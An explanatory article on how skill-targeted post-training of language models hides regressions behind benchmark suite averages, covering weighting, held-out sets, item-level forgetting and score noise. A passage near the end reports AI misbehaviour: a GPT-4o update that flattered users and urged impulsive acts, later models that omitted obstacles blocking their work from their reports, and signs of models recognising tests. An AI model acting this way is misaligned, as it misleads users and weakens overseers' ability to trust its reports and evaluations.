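# Hidden tradeoffs across evaluation suites when post-training targets specific skills

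## Targeted post-training and the benchmark suites that judge it

A large language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on a large body of general text, in a stage called pretraining. Post-training is all later training, and it turns a program that continues text into one that answers requests. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, illustrates the change with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". After pretraining alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence correctly, but instead of stopping it continues with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same model, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

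Targeted post-training aims to improve a specific skill, such as arithmetic or writing code, rather than general usefulness. Developers choose data or rewards that they expect to improve the skill, then check the result with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An evaluation suite is a fixed set of benchmarks on which every version of a model gets a score. Differences between versions are in percentage points, shortened to "points", so a rise from 70% to 71% is a gain of one point. A regression is a fall in a score or an ability after training.

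In *Lecture 12* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert tells students that every training decision rests on benchmark scores, including which version of a model to release.

### One development cycle

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of targeted post-training in practice. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and also trains its own. The playbook describes how it built SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Users can type "/think" to get long step-by-step reasoning before the answer, or "/no_think" to get a short reply.

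The team suspected that SmolLM3 would struggle in multi-turn conversations, because in an earlier project a model trained only on single exchanges of reasoning had done poorly once a conversation ran to several turns. To test this, they took multi-turn prompts from an existing benchmark, randomly inserted the two commands that turn reasoning on and off, and checked whether the model's reasoning block was full or empty as the command required. SmolLM3 failed badly at switching its reasoning on after the first turn.

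The team then had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, extend single-turn instructions from a public dataset into conversations and write out the reasoning for each turn. Using a model to write training data is now common, and Lambert explains in *Lecture 7* of the same course that it is cheaper and faster than paying people. The team added the new dataset to a starting mixture of about 97,000 examples, trained again, and scored the new checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). The score on the switching test improved dramatically, and the team kept the dataset. The first baseline runs had taken between 30 and 90 minutes on a single machine with eight GPUs, so a group working at this scale can repeat the process many times.

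In this cycle the switching test was the target benchmark, meaning it measured the skill that the training aimed to improve. Every other benchmark in the suite was off-target. Hugging Face listed nine public benchmarks, from a mathematics contest with 30 problems to a multilingual knowledge test with 590,000 questions, which the team cut to 6,400 for routine checks. The team also kept running its pretraining benchmarks to catch regressions in the original model's abilities. One stated goal was to preserve the model's ability to understand long documents, but the benchmark for it, RULER, only became available a few days before release. Until then, a regression in that ability could have gone unnoticed.

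Some abilities had no benchmark. When the team chatted with an early checkpoint and told it to play a pirate, the model did not do so. A bug had deleted the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, from every training example. The benchmark scores had looked fine despite the bug, and fixing it did not change them.

Before keeping or rejecting a new checkpoint, the team needs to know all three of the following: whether the target skill improved, whether anything else got worse, and whether either change is larger than the noise, the amount by which scores move through chance alone. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes candidates that improved the target skill but were not chosen. Some training runs of its 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 84.8% on IFEval, which tests whether a model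 obeys precise instructions. These models tended to do worse elsewhere, which lowered their overall average. The released model scored 87.6% on GSM8K and 82.4% on IFEval.

### Ways of training

Most post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with example answers and adjusts its parameters to make those answers more probable, token by token. To target a skill, a team changes the examples in the dataset. The Tülu 3 dataset had 939,344 prompts, including about 220,000 math problems that the team generated by asking a stronger model to write them from the viewpoints of many invented people.

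Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict those labels, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without that second model.

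Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers, rewarding good ones. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs, the reward doesn't require a model of human preferences. Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of 10 to answers that passed the check and 0 to those that failed.

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a student trained to imitate text the teacher has written never encounters its own mistakes during training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to a chess teacher grading every move of the pupil's own game, whereas in RL the pupil learns only who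 won.

Teams combine these methods. Tülu 3, a family of models from 2024, was trained with SFT, then DPO, then RL with checkable rewards. The Tülu 3 paper reports scores for the checkpoint at the end of each stage, which is why the models remain useful for studying tradeoffs.

### From one question to a suite average

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. A typical item from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is a question about GDP per person in the United States in 1850, with four dollar amounts to choose from. One way to mark it is to take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The model writes nothing, and the result is the same every time. According to Lambert, the standard for post-trained models since about 2024 has been to let the model write a full response and have a program find the answer in it.

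The marking program has to find the answer in the model's response, and its rules for doing so differ between benchmarks. For AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, the Tülu 3 prompt tells the model to finish with the phrase "Therefore, the answer is" and a letter. The program looks for the last occurrence of that phrase. If there is none, it tries looser wordings such as "answer is", then the last letter in parentheses, then the last capital letter standing alone. For GSM8K, the program takes the last number in the response, so a model that solves the problem but then mentions a different number gets no credit.

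Other benchmarks are scored differently. HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, runs the model's code against tests, and the Tülu 3 version counts an item as solved if at least one of ten attempts passes. AlpacaEval 2 uses another language model to compare each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the share of comparisons won, corrected for length. The safety tests use a classifier to decide whether a response was a refusal. For the strongest models of 2026, an item is often a whole job, such as fixing a bug in a real software project, which the model does with tools in a sandbox. Lambert estimates that running a modern suite of that kind in depth costs more than $100,000.

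Most benchmark scores are the percentage of items marked correct, and the suite average combines all the scores into one number. Lambert and colleagues take the unweighted mean of the twelve entries in their development suite. Their final 8-billion-parameter model averages 65.1, with scores ranging from 29.1 on PopQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, to 87.6 on GSM8K. The mean combines percentages of correct answers with a rate of wins against another model, and the safety entry is itself a mean of six tests.

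A single score makes it easy to rank things. *OpenDataArena* (2025) uses one to rank training data. Its pipeline trains the same base model separately on each of more than 120 public datasets, scores each resulting model on over 22 benchmarks, and treats the aggregate as a measure of the dataset's value. AI agents that do post-training themselves are also judged by a single score. In the test on Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, an agent gets a small base model, one GPU and ten hours to improve the model with its own choice of method, and its final score is an average over four base models and seven benchmarks.

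### Development and held-out benchmarks

If a team tries twenty data mixtures and keeps the one with the best IFEval score, that mixture is probably good, but its score probably also reflects some luck or a fit with the way IFEval words its instructions. The score is therefore a little too high. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide to testing language models, calls such reporting "slightly biased". The size of the bias depends on how many mixtures the team compared.

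The remedy is to divide the suite. Development benchmarks are the ones whose scores the team consults while making choices. Held-out benchmarks stay out of sight until the choices are over. Lambert and colleagues divided theirs by skill:

| Skill | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
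| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Mean of six tests | None |

The team did not look at held-out scores while developing the models. It also searched the training data for overlap with the benchmarks, since a model trained on the questions may have memorized the answers. A benchmark item counted as overlapping if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token runs that also occurred in a single training example. The team dropped every dataset that overlapped with more than 2% of the items in a held-out benchmark. For development benchmarks, if dropping the whole dataset would have noticeably reduced the model's performance, the team removed only the matching examples.

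This division is separate from the one between target and off-target benchmarks. For a team training a model to follow instructions, IFEval and IFEval-OOD are both target benchmarks, but only IFEval-OOD is held out. GSM8K and DeepMind Mathematics are both off-target, and the team would see only GSM8K results during development. If a regression in mathematics appeared only on DeepMind Mathematics, the team would discover it after making its last development decision. The Tülu 3 suite has no held-out safety benchmark.

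IFEval has 25 types of constraint, such as a required number of paragraphs. For the held-out IFEval-OOD, the team wrote 52 new ones, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on the old constraints and 24.3% on the new. The new constraints may just be harder, since Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model also fell, from 80.6% to 26.1%. But an SFT checkpoint trained without the team's generated data, which included nearly 30,000 examples written to IFEval's own constraint types, scored 19 points lower on IFEval and no lower on IFEval-OOD. Much of the apparent gain in instruction following was therefore limited to those 25 types.

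Some projects use the same benchmark items to select a model and to report its final score. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), AI agents score each trial on half the items of nearly every target benchmark and use the results to choose both the training recipe and the checkpoint. The final score comes from the complete benchmarks, so for most of them, half the items had already been used for selection. Outsiders cannot tell whether the leading companies do the same. Lambert reports that these companies work to raise scores on about 50 priority benchmarks, publish results on a subset, and do not disclose which public benchmarks they held out.

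## How a suite average combines gains and regressions

A suite average is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so its change after training is the same weighted sum of the changes in those scores. For a suite of m benchmarks:

change in average = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ

Here d₁ is the change on the first benchmark, in points, and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The weights add up to 1, and in an unweighted mean each is 1/m. In a suite of twelve benchmarks, an 11-point fall on one leaves the unweighted mean unchanged if each of the other eleven rises by one point.

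An unweighted mean still gives more weight to some skills than others, because the suite's designers choose how many entries each skill gets. In the Tülu 3 development suite, mathematics has two of the twelve entries, while six safety tests share one. Each safety test therefore has a weight of 1/72, so a 10-point fall on one lowers the suite average by 0.14 points. The same fall on GSM8K lowers it by 0.83 points. Coding also has two entries, HumanEval and HumanEval+, but the second consists of the same tasks with stricter checks, so an improvement on those tasks counts roughly twice.

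A team could instead pool the items of all benchmarks and report the share the model got right, but this gives nearly all the weight to the largest benchmarks. If SmolLM3's 30-problem mathematics contest were pooled with the full multilingual test of 590,000 questions, the contest would barely affect the score. Under equal benchmark weights, one contest problem moves the average as much as nearly 20,000 multilingual questions, so chance results on small benchmarks have considerable influence.

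If every benchmark score rises, the average rises whatever the weights are. If some scores fall, the weights affect the size of the reported gain and can turn it into a loss.

### Qwen3-32B between two stages of training

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B at successive stages of its post-training, so we can apply the formula to a real case. Stage 1 trained the model on examples of long step-by-step reasoning, and Stage 2 used RL on mathematics and coding. Stage 3 fine-tuned the model on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning, so that it could give both kinds. Stage 4 used RL on a broad range of general tasks.

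Twelve benchmarks have scores from both Stage 2 and Stage 4 with the model's reasoning switched on. An asterisk marks the developers' in-house tests.

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Stage 2 | Stage 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | LiveBench | Mixed tasks | 68.6 | 74.9 | +6.3 |
| General | Arena-Hard | Difficult user requests | 86.8 | 93.8 | +7.0 |
| General | CounterFactQA* | Spotting questions with false premises | 50.4 | 68.1 | +17.7 |
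| Instructions | IFEval | Precise instructions | 73.0 | 85.0 | +12.0 |
| Instructions | Multi-IF | Instructions over several turns | 61.4 | 73.0 | +11.6 |
| Instructions | LengthCtrl* | Writing to a set length | 62.6 | 73.5 | +10.9 |
| Agent | BFCL v3 | Calling software tools | 69.0 | 70.3 | +1.3 |
| Agent | ToolUse* | Calling software tools | 63.3 | 85.5 | +22.2 |
| Knowledge and science | MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | 91.4 | 90.9 | −0.5 |
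| Knowledge and science | GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 68.8 | 68.4 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics and coding | AIME'24 | Contest mathematics | 83.8 | 81.4 | −2.4 |
| Mathematics and coding | LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 68.4 | 65.7 | −2.7 |

The unweighted mean rises 6.9 points, from 70.6 to 77.5. The eight benchmarks that rose add 7.4 points to it, and the four that fell subtract 0.5. ToolUse alone adds 1.85 points, more than three times the combined loss from those four. Someone who saw only the average could not tell that scores had dropped in mathematics and coding, the two skills trained in Stage 2.

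The drops are small. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so 2.4 points is less than one problem, and chance may explain part of it. But both scores fell in Stage 3 and again in Stage 4. The AIME'24 change also looks larger when measured by failed attempts, which rose from 16.2% to 18.6%, a relative increase of about 15%.

Other reasonable weightings give a different gain. With equal weight for each of the five categories, the rise is 6.1 points instead of 6.9, because mathematics and coding count for a fifth of the total instead of a sixth. Dropping the three in-house tests, which outsiders cannot run, reduces the gain much more, to an average of 3.6 points on the nine public benchmarks. Those three tests therefore account for about 60% of the original gain. The developers say they added them to monitor abilities that their other benchmarks missed, which is sensible. But such tests are likely to cover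 what the later stages were meant to improve, so each one added gives the targeted skills more weight in the average.

The four benchmarks for knowledge, science, mathematics and code fell by 1.5 points on average, but few users want the model only for those subjects. The overall change would be negative only if mathematics and coding received more than 76% of the total weight, with the other four categories sharing the rest equally. The developers' view that the model became more versatile therefore holds under most weightings a general user might choose.

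The *Qwen3 Technical Report* notes the drops on AIME'24 and LiveCodeBench and suggests that training on a wider range of tasks may have weakened the model's specialized ability on hard problems. The team chose to accept this tradeoff. With reasoning switched off, AIME'24 instead rose from 28.5 to 31.0 between Stage 3 and Stage 4, while MMLU-Redux fell by a point. The same stage of training therefore moved AIME'24 in opposite directions depending on whether reasoning was on, which a suite covering only one mode would have missed.

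### Items that move in opposite directions

A benchmark score is an average over items, so gains and losses can also cancel within a single benchmark. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted the items that went from right to wrong after training, which they call forgetting, and those that went from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer. The change in the benchmark score is the share of items gained minus the share lost. If 80 of 1,000 questions go from wrong to right and 60 go from right to wrong, the score rises by 2 percentage points, even though the results on 140 questions have changed.

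Their argument for counting this way is that facts are not interchangeable. A model that learns the name of one US president and loses another's gets the same score as before, but a user who asks about the second president now gets a wrong answer. The argument is weaker for a skill like long multiplication, where the test items are more or less random samples of one ability. A model that fails different problems than before may be just as good at multiplying.

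On multiple-choice tests, some of the changes are due to luck. To estimate how many, Harmon and colleagues assume that the model either reliably gives the right answer to a question or picks at random among the k options. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times as often as they are right, so the share of answers that are right by luck is the share of wrong answers divided by k − 1.

Take a model that scores 80% on a test with four options, then 70% after training. Before training it got 20% of the questions wrong, so about 6.7% were lucky guesses and it really knew 73.3%. After training it gets 30% wrong. If luck before training is independent of luck afterwards, the share of questions that go from a lucky guess to a wrong answer should be 6.7% × 30%, or 2%. The method subtracts this from the observed share and replaces any negative result with zero. If 10% of the questions went from right to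 wrong, 8% remain after the correction. (The paper puts the figure for this example at about 6%, but its formula gives 8%.)

The share of items expected to move from wrong to right by luck is 20% × 10%, also 2%. The two estimates are always equal because both equal the product of the two error rates divided by k − 1. The correction therefore reduces both counts by the same amount and does not change their difference, unless one of them reaches zero. For two models that guess at random on true-or-false questions, we expect a quarter of the items to change in each direction, and the correction removes all of them.

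Models often have partial knowledge of an answer. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess correctly more often than the formula allows for, so some of its lucky guesses will be counted as knowledge gained or lost. Harmon and colleagues also caution that a model may still have a fact but fail to produce it under a given prompt, so a newly wrong answer doesn't prove lost knowledge.

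They applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks that they divided into close to 100 subjects and then grouped into nine categories. The results depended on the type of training:

| Type of training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale further training of a base model on code or mathematics | Low to moderate in all categories, higher for mathematics models | Low |
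| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest in culture and knowledge | Moderate, highest in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, moderate in knowledge, large in culture | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

Instruction tuning here means training a base model, which has only been pretrained, to respond to requests. In the first two rows, larger models forgot less than smaller ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is an exception in the third row because it forgot a substantial amount across many categories. In the last row, the team found no single factor that explained the differences between models.

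These losses are much smaller than those in most earlier research on forgetting, which often trained a model on one narrow task after another. Harmon and colleagues take this as a sign that such experiments differ from how developers post-train models in practice. The first row of the table is the most relevant to targeted training. Models specialized in code or mathematics rarely improved at anything else, and no single category accounted for their losses. A loss spread thinly over many subjects is hard to see in any one benchmark score. The instruction-tuned models instead had losses concentrated in culture and knowledge and gains in mathematics, and the gains would offset the losses in an average over all subjects.

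### Ten answers to each question

One answer per item is a poor guide to whether a model has changed on that item. If a model gets a question right half the time, its result will differ between two runs about half the time, even with no training in between. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore had each model answer every question ten times. The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, and were split equally between physics, law, psychology and economics. The main comparison was between the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

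Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, the equivalent of 32 more correct answers in a single pass through the 2,000 questions. To examine changes on individual questions, Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where researchers use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the test's unreliability could explain. The index divides the change by an estimate of its noise. For this pair of models, a question counted as reliably changed if the number of correct answers out of ten rose or fell by at least two.

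By this standard, performance improved on 11.0% of the questions and declined on 10.3%. The remaining 78.7% showed no reliable change, often because both models always got the question right or always got it wrong. After excluding the 1,048 such questions, the paper counts 321 that improved and 270 that declined. These counts don't match the percentages, which come to about 220 and 206 questions, and excluding unchanged questions should not affect how many changed. By either count, losses are nearly as common as gains, and the net improvement of 1.6 points is small compared with both.

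The number of real losses is less certain. The index uses one estimate of noise for all questions, including the many on which the answers never vary. When both models get a question right half the time, the number of correct answers in two batches of ten typically differs by about two by chance, which is enough to count as a reliable change. Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times as a check. In 95% of the shuffles, no more than 229 questions improved, and the limit for deterioration was the same. The counts of 321 and 270 exceed that limit, but 220 and 206 do not, so the result depends on which set of counts is correct.

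Other results in the study are harder to attribute to chance. Among the questions that changed reliably, the median shift was five answers out of ten. The changes also differed by subject, which noise alone would not explain. Llama 3.1 improved on more questions than it got worse on in economics, law and psychology, but in physics it improved on only about two for every three that got worse. In a second comparison, between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose 2.8 points overall, and law was the one subject where it fell.

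Cacioli compared the ten-answer results for the Llama models with the usual method, in which each model gives only its most probable answer. That method flagged 329 questions as changed, but a quarter of them had not changed reliably. It also missed 42% of the questions that had changed reliably. Simple counts of items that flip between right and wrong probably contain both kinds of error, and the correction for guessing can only partly remove them.

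Llama 3.1 differed from Llama 3 in many ways, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of training for a particular skill on physics performance. It does show that a benchmark score can rise slightly while performance in one of the benchmark's subjects falls.

### Abilities outside the suite

An ability that no benchmark measures has a weight of zero, so it can get much worse without affecting the average. One well-documented example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company had wanted to make the model more intuitive and helpful. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it pleased people at the expense of honesty or their own good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the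 model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they did harm. During RL, the model's reward is a weighted mixture of several signals, much as a suite average is a weighted mixture of scores, so adding a signal reduces the relative influence of the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback added to the problem because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's account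 includes no experiment that separates the effect of each change.

Before the launch, the new model had done well on OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. It had also done well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the model to a small group of users and compared their reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with those of other users. Because training had rewarded the model for the same kind of rating, the A/B test partly measured what the model had been trained to improve, and it offered little protection against answers that people liked but that served them badly.

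None of OpenAI's pre-release tests for one model measured sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk for some time and was researching related problems, but it had not made that research part of its release process. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against good scores and favourable user data and chose to launch, a decision it later called wrong.

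OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, but adding one to an average would not have helped much. In a suite of 50 benchmarks, a 20-point fall on a sycophancy test would lower the mean by only 0.4 points, and a modest gain in coding could offset it. OpenAI also promised to treat behavioural faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. This addresses the averaging problem because good results elsewhere cannot offset a failure on a test that can block a release on its own.

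Behaviour can also worsen in one respect while most related scores stay level. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the more economical GPT-6.2 Sol. Both scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. However, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who relies on a model's summary may then not learn that part of the job is missing. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

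OpenAI reported these two tests separately, so users could learn about the regression, which a single alignment score might have hidden. The company has not attributed the regression to a training step, so the case is evidence that performance changed unevenly between versions, but not that targeted training was the cause.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the two models, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground. OpenAI's report says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and the challenges facing the models to become harder.

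## How far scores move by chance

Qwen3-32B's score on AIME'24 fell by 2.4 points between two stages of post-training, and accuracy on Cacioli's 2,000 questions rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. To interpret changes of this size, a tester has to know how much scores vary when the model's ability stays the same. Published measurements of this variation range from a few tenths of a point to more than 40 points, depending on the benchmark and on what changes between measurements.

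### Which items, and which answers

A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions its makers could have written. A different sample of equal quality would give a somewhat different score, and this variation is called item-sampling noise. Generation noise is the variation in one checkpoint's answers when it is given the same items repeatedly. It arises because language models normally pick each token at random from the probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick a less probable token.

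Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance, a standard result in statistics. The variance of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If p is the model's chance of answering a given item correctly, then:

total variance = variance of p between items + average of p(1 − p)

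The first term, the item-sampling part, is large when some items are easy for the model and others are hard. The second, the generation part, is large when the model gets many items right only some of the time.

Take a benchmark of 100 items. The model always solves 40 of them, never solves 20, and solves the remaining 40 half the time, so its expected score is 60%. The variance of p between items is 0.14 and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.10, for a total of 0.24. Dividing each by the number of items and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the one that unlimited measurement would give. It is 3.7 points for the choice of items, 3.2 points for generation and 4.9 points for both together. (The parts don't add up to the total because variances add and standard errors do not.)

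If the model answers every item ten times, the generation part falls from 3.2 points to 1.0, but the total only falls from 4.9 to 3.9. More repeats cannot bring the total below 3.7. Using four times as many items would halve both parts.

Many evaluators report only the spread between repeated runs, which leaves out item-sampling noise. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never change their answers. Rerunning the test would show no variation. But the number of correct answers in such a sample has a standard deviation of about 5, so the first model could easily have scored higher on another 100 questions. Item-sampling noise is irrelevant only when the tester cares about those exact questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public.

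For a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, the standard error is about 4 points. When two models answer the same items, much of the item-sampling error cancels, because items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Wang measured the remaining error for a very large number of model pairs and found that generation error was usually larger than item-sampling error. On MATH500's 500 competition problems, item-sampling error was typically less than half the generation error. On SWE-bench Verified's 500 real software bugs, it was about a sixth of the generation error for two training runs from the same checkpoint.

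Lowering the temperature changes the source of the noise but does not remove it. On CRUXEval, a test of predicting what code does, most of the noise came from generation at a temperature of 0.8 and from item sampling at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. For a single model on right-or-wrong items, the total variance equals the accuracy times one minus the accuracy, so it changes only if the accuracy does. An item that the model solves half the time at a high temperature becomes one that it nearly always or nearly never solves at a low temperature, which turns generation noise into item-sampling noise.

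### Repeated runs of one checkpoint

The most useful table of generation noise is in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers ran their post-training evaluation suite three times on each of 14 models, at a temperature of 0.6. For each benchmark, they computed the standard deviation of each model's three scores, then averaged those deviations across the models.

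| Benchmark | What it tests | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval | Comparisons with another model's answers | 1.24 |
| IFEval | Precise instructions | 0.88 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 0.56 |
| Omega | Mathematics | 0.56 |
| AIME 2024, mean of 32 answers | Contest mathematics | 0.54 |
| HumanEval+ | Small programming tasks | 0.46 |
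| AGIEval | Exam questions | 0.43 |
| BigBenchHard | Mixed reasoning | 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench, mean of 10 answers | Programming problems | 0.29 |
| MBPP+ | Small programming tasks | 0.27 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.25 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.22 |
| PopQA | Obscure facts | 0.16 |

The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 (about 1.4) times that of either run. On GPQA this is about 2.1 points, so a model that scores 2 points higher may not have changed. On MMLU it is 0.3 points. These figures leave out item-sampling noise, so they are a lower limit on the uncertainty.

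Scores on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench would vary much more without repetition. Averaging ten independent answers divides the standard deviation by √10, so a single run of LiveCodeBench should have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, close to IFEval's. For AIME 2024, with 32 answers to each problem, the implied standard deviation of a single run is about 3 points. Lambert explains in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that LiveCodeBench was noisy but took little compute to run because it has few prompts, and that running it ten times per model moved it out of the high-variance group. Repetition adds to the compute needed for evaluation, which took between 10% and 20% of the computing budget while Ettinger and colleagues were developing the recipe for their 7-billion-parameter model.

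A standard deviation from three runs of one model is very rough, which is a good reason to average over 14 models. Testers who keep the result for every item can get a more precise estimate, because each item provides evidence of how often the answers vary. In a simulation with 100 coin-flip items and five runs, Wang found that an estimate based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the item results.

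*H-Scale* (2026), a paper on storing model parameters in fewer bits, reports a second set of measurements. Over three runs, the standard deviations on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.06 to 1.00 points, with a median of 0.39. For averages over suites of five and eight benchmarks, the median was 0.14, which is about the reduction one would expect because independent errors partly cancel in an average. A half-point gain in a suite average is therefore easier to detect than a half-point regression on one benchmark, since the gain is well outside the average's usual run-to-run variation, while a single benchmark can easily lose that much by chance.

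### One recipe, three training runs

Repeatedly evaluating one checkpoint cannot show how the scores would have differed if the developers had trained the model again. Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different scores if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine every random choice in a run. This variation is called training-seed noise.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, discovered the importance of chance variation in scores late in their project. They were fine-tuning models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason step by step in Greek. Before training, none of 1,000 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) was mainly in Greek, even though the questions were. Roughly half of the approximately 118,000 training examples included reasoning, and the rest were ordinary instructions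 with direct answers. Commercial models had written most of the reasoning by solving translated questions in Greek, and the team discarded their solutions with wrong final answers. Training used LoRA, a method that adjusts a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The team measured accuracy on 1,000 Greek items covering mathematics, commonsense and logic. Each model answered each item once using greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. Alibaba's Qwen model scored 77.2 before training, and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5. For several weeks the team blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration of the Qwen model three times, using only the examples with reasoning. The three runs differed only in the seed, which set the starting values of the added parameters and the order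 of the examples.

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than any data or recipe effect they had measured, and about twice the ±3.4-point sampling error they give for 1,000 items. They withdrew five conclusions.

In another experiment, they ranked the reasoning examples by how much visible checking and backtracking each contained, then trained one model on the top quarter and another on a random quarter. The model trained on the top quarter scored 69.5, only 0.5 points higher than the other, though the team had predicted a gap of more than 2 points. A model trained on all the examples also scored 69.5, so without the random quarter for comparison, a developer might have concluded that careful selection makes most of the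 data unnecessary. With one training run for each version, the experiment can't rule out a benefit of the predicted size, but it gives no reason to believe in one.

The standard deviation of the three seed results is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true value, which is wide because three runs are too few to estimate a spread precisely. The calculation also assumes that results follow a bell curve, which these may not. Two runs agree closely and one is far below, so they suspect an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three. That rate is just as uncertain, since one failure in three runs is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 91%.

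Most of the fall in the low run came from logic. The logic items ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the logic score is the average success rate over those three classes. In one model, changing the seed cut the success rate on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model began to answer "unknown" instead, but did not affect the other two classes. This takes about 22 points off the logic score and, if the three subjects count equally, more than 7 off the overall score. The paper describes the change as a shift in the model's default answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability. A small change in behaviour can therefore change a score substantially when many items depend on the same habit.

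The three models hardly differed in the traits the training was meant to change. All three reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words, compared with about 1,010 for the original model. The word counts are the better evidence of this consistency, because the language measure was already at its maximum and had little room to vary. The 7.7-point range comes from only one model and one recipe, and the paper cautions against assuming the same figure for others.

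### Why some recipes are steadier than others

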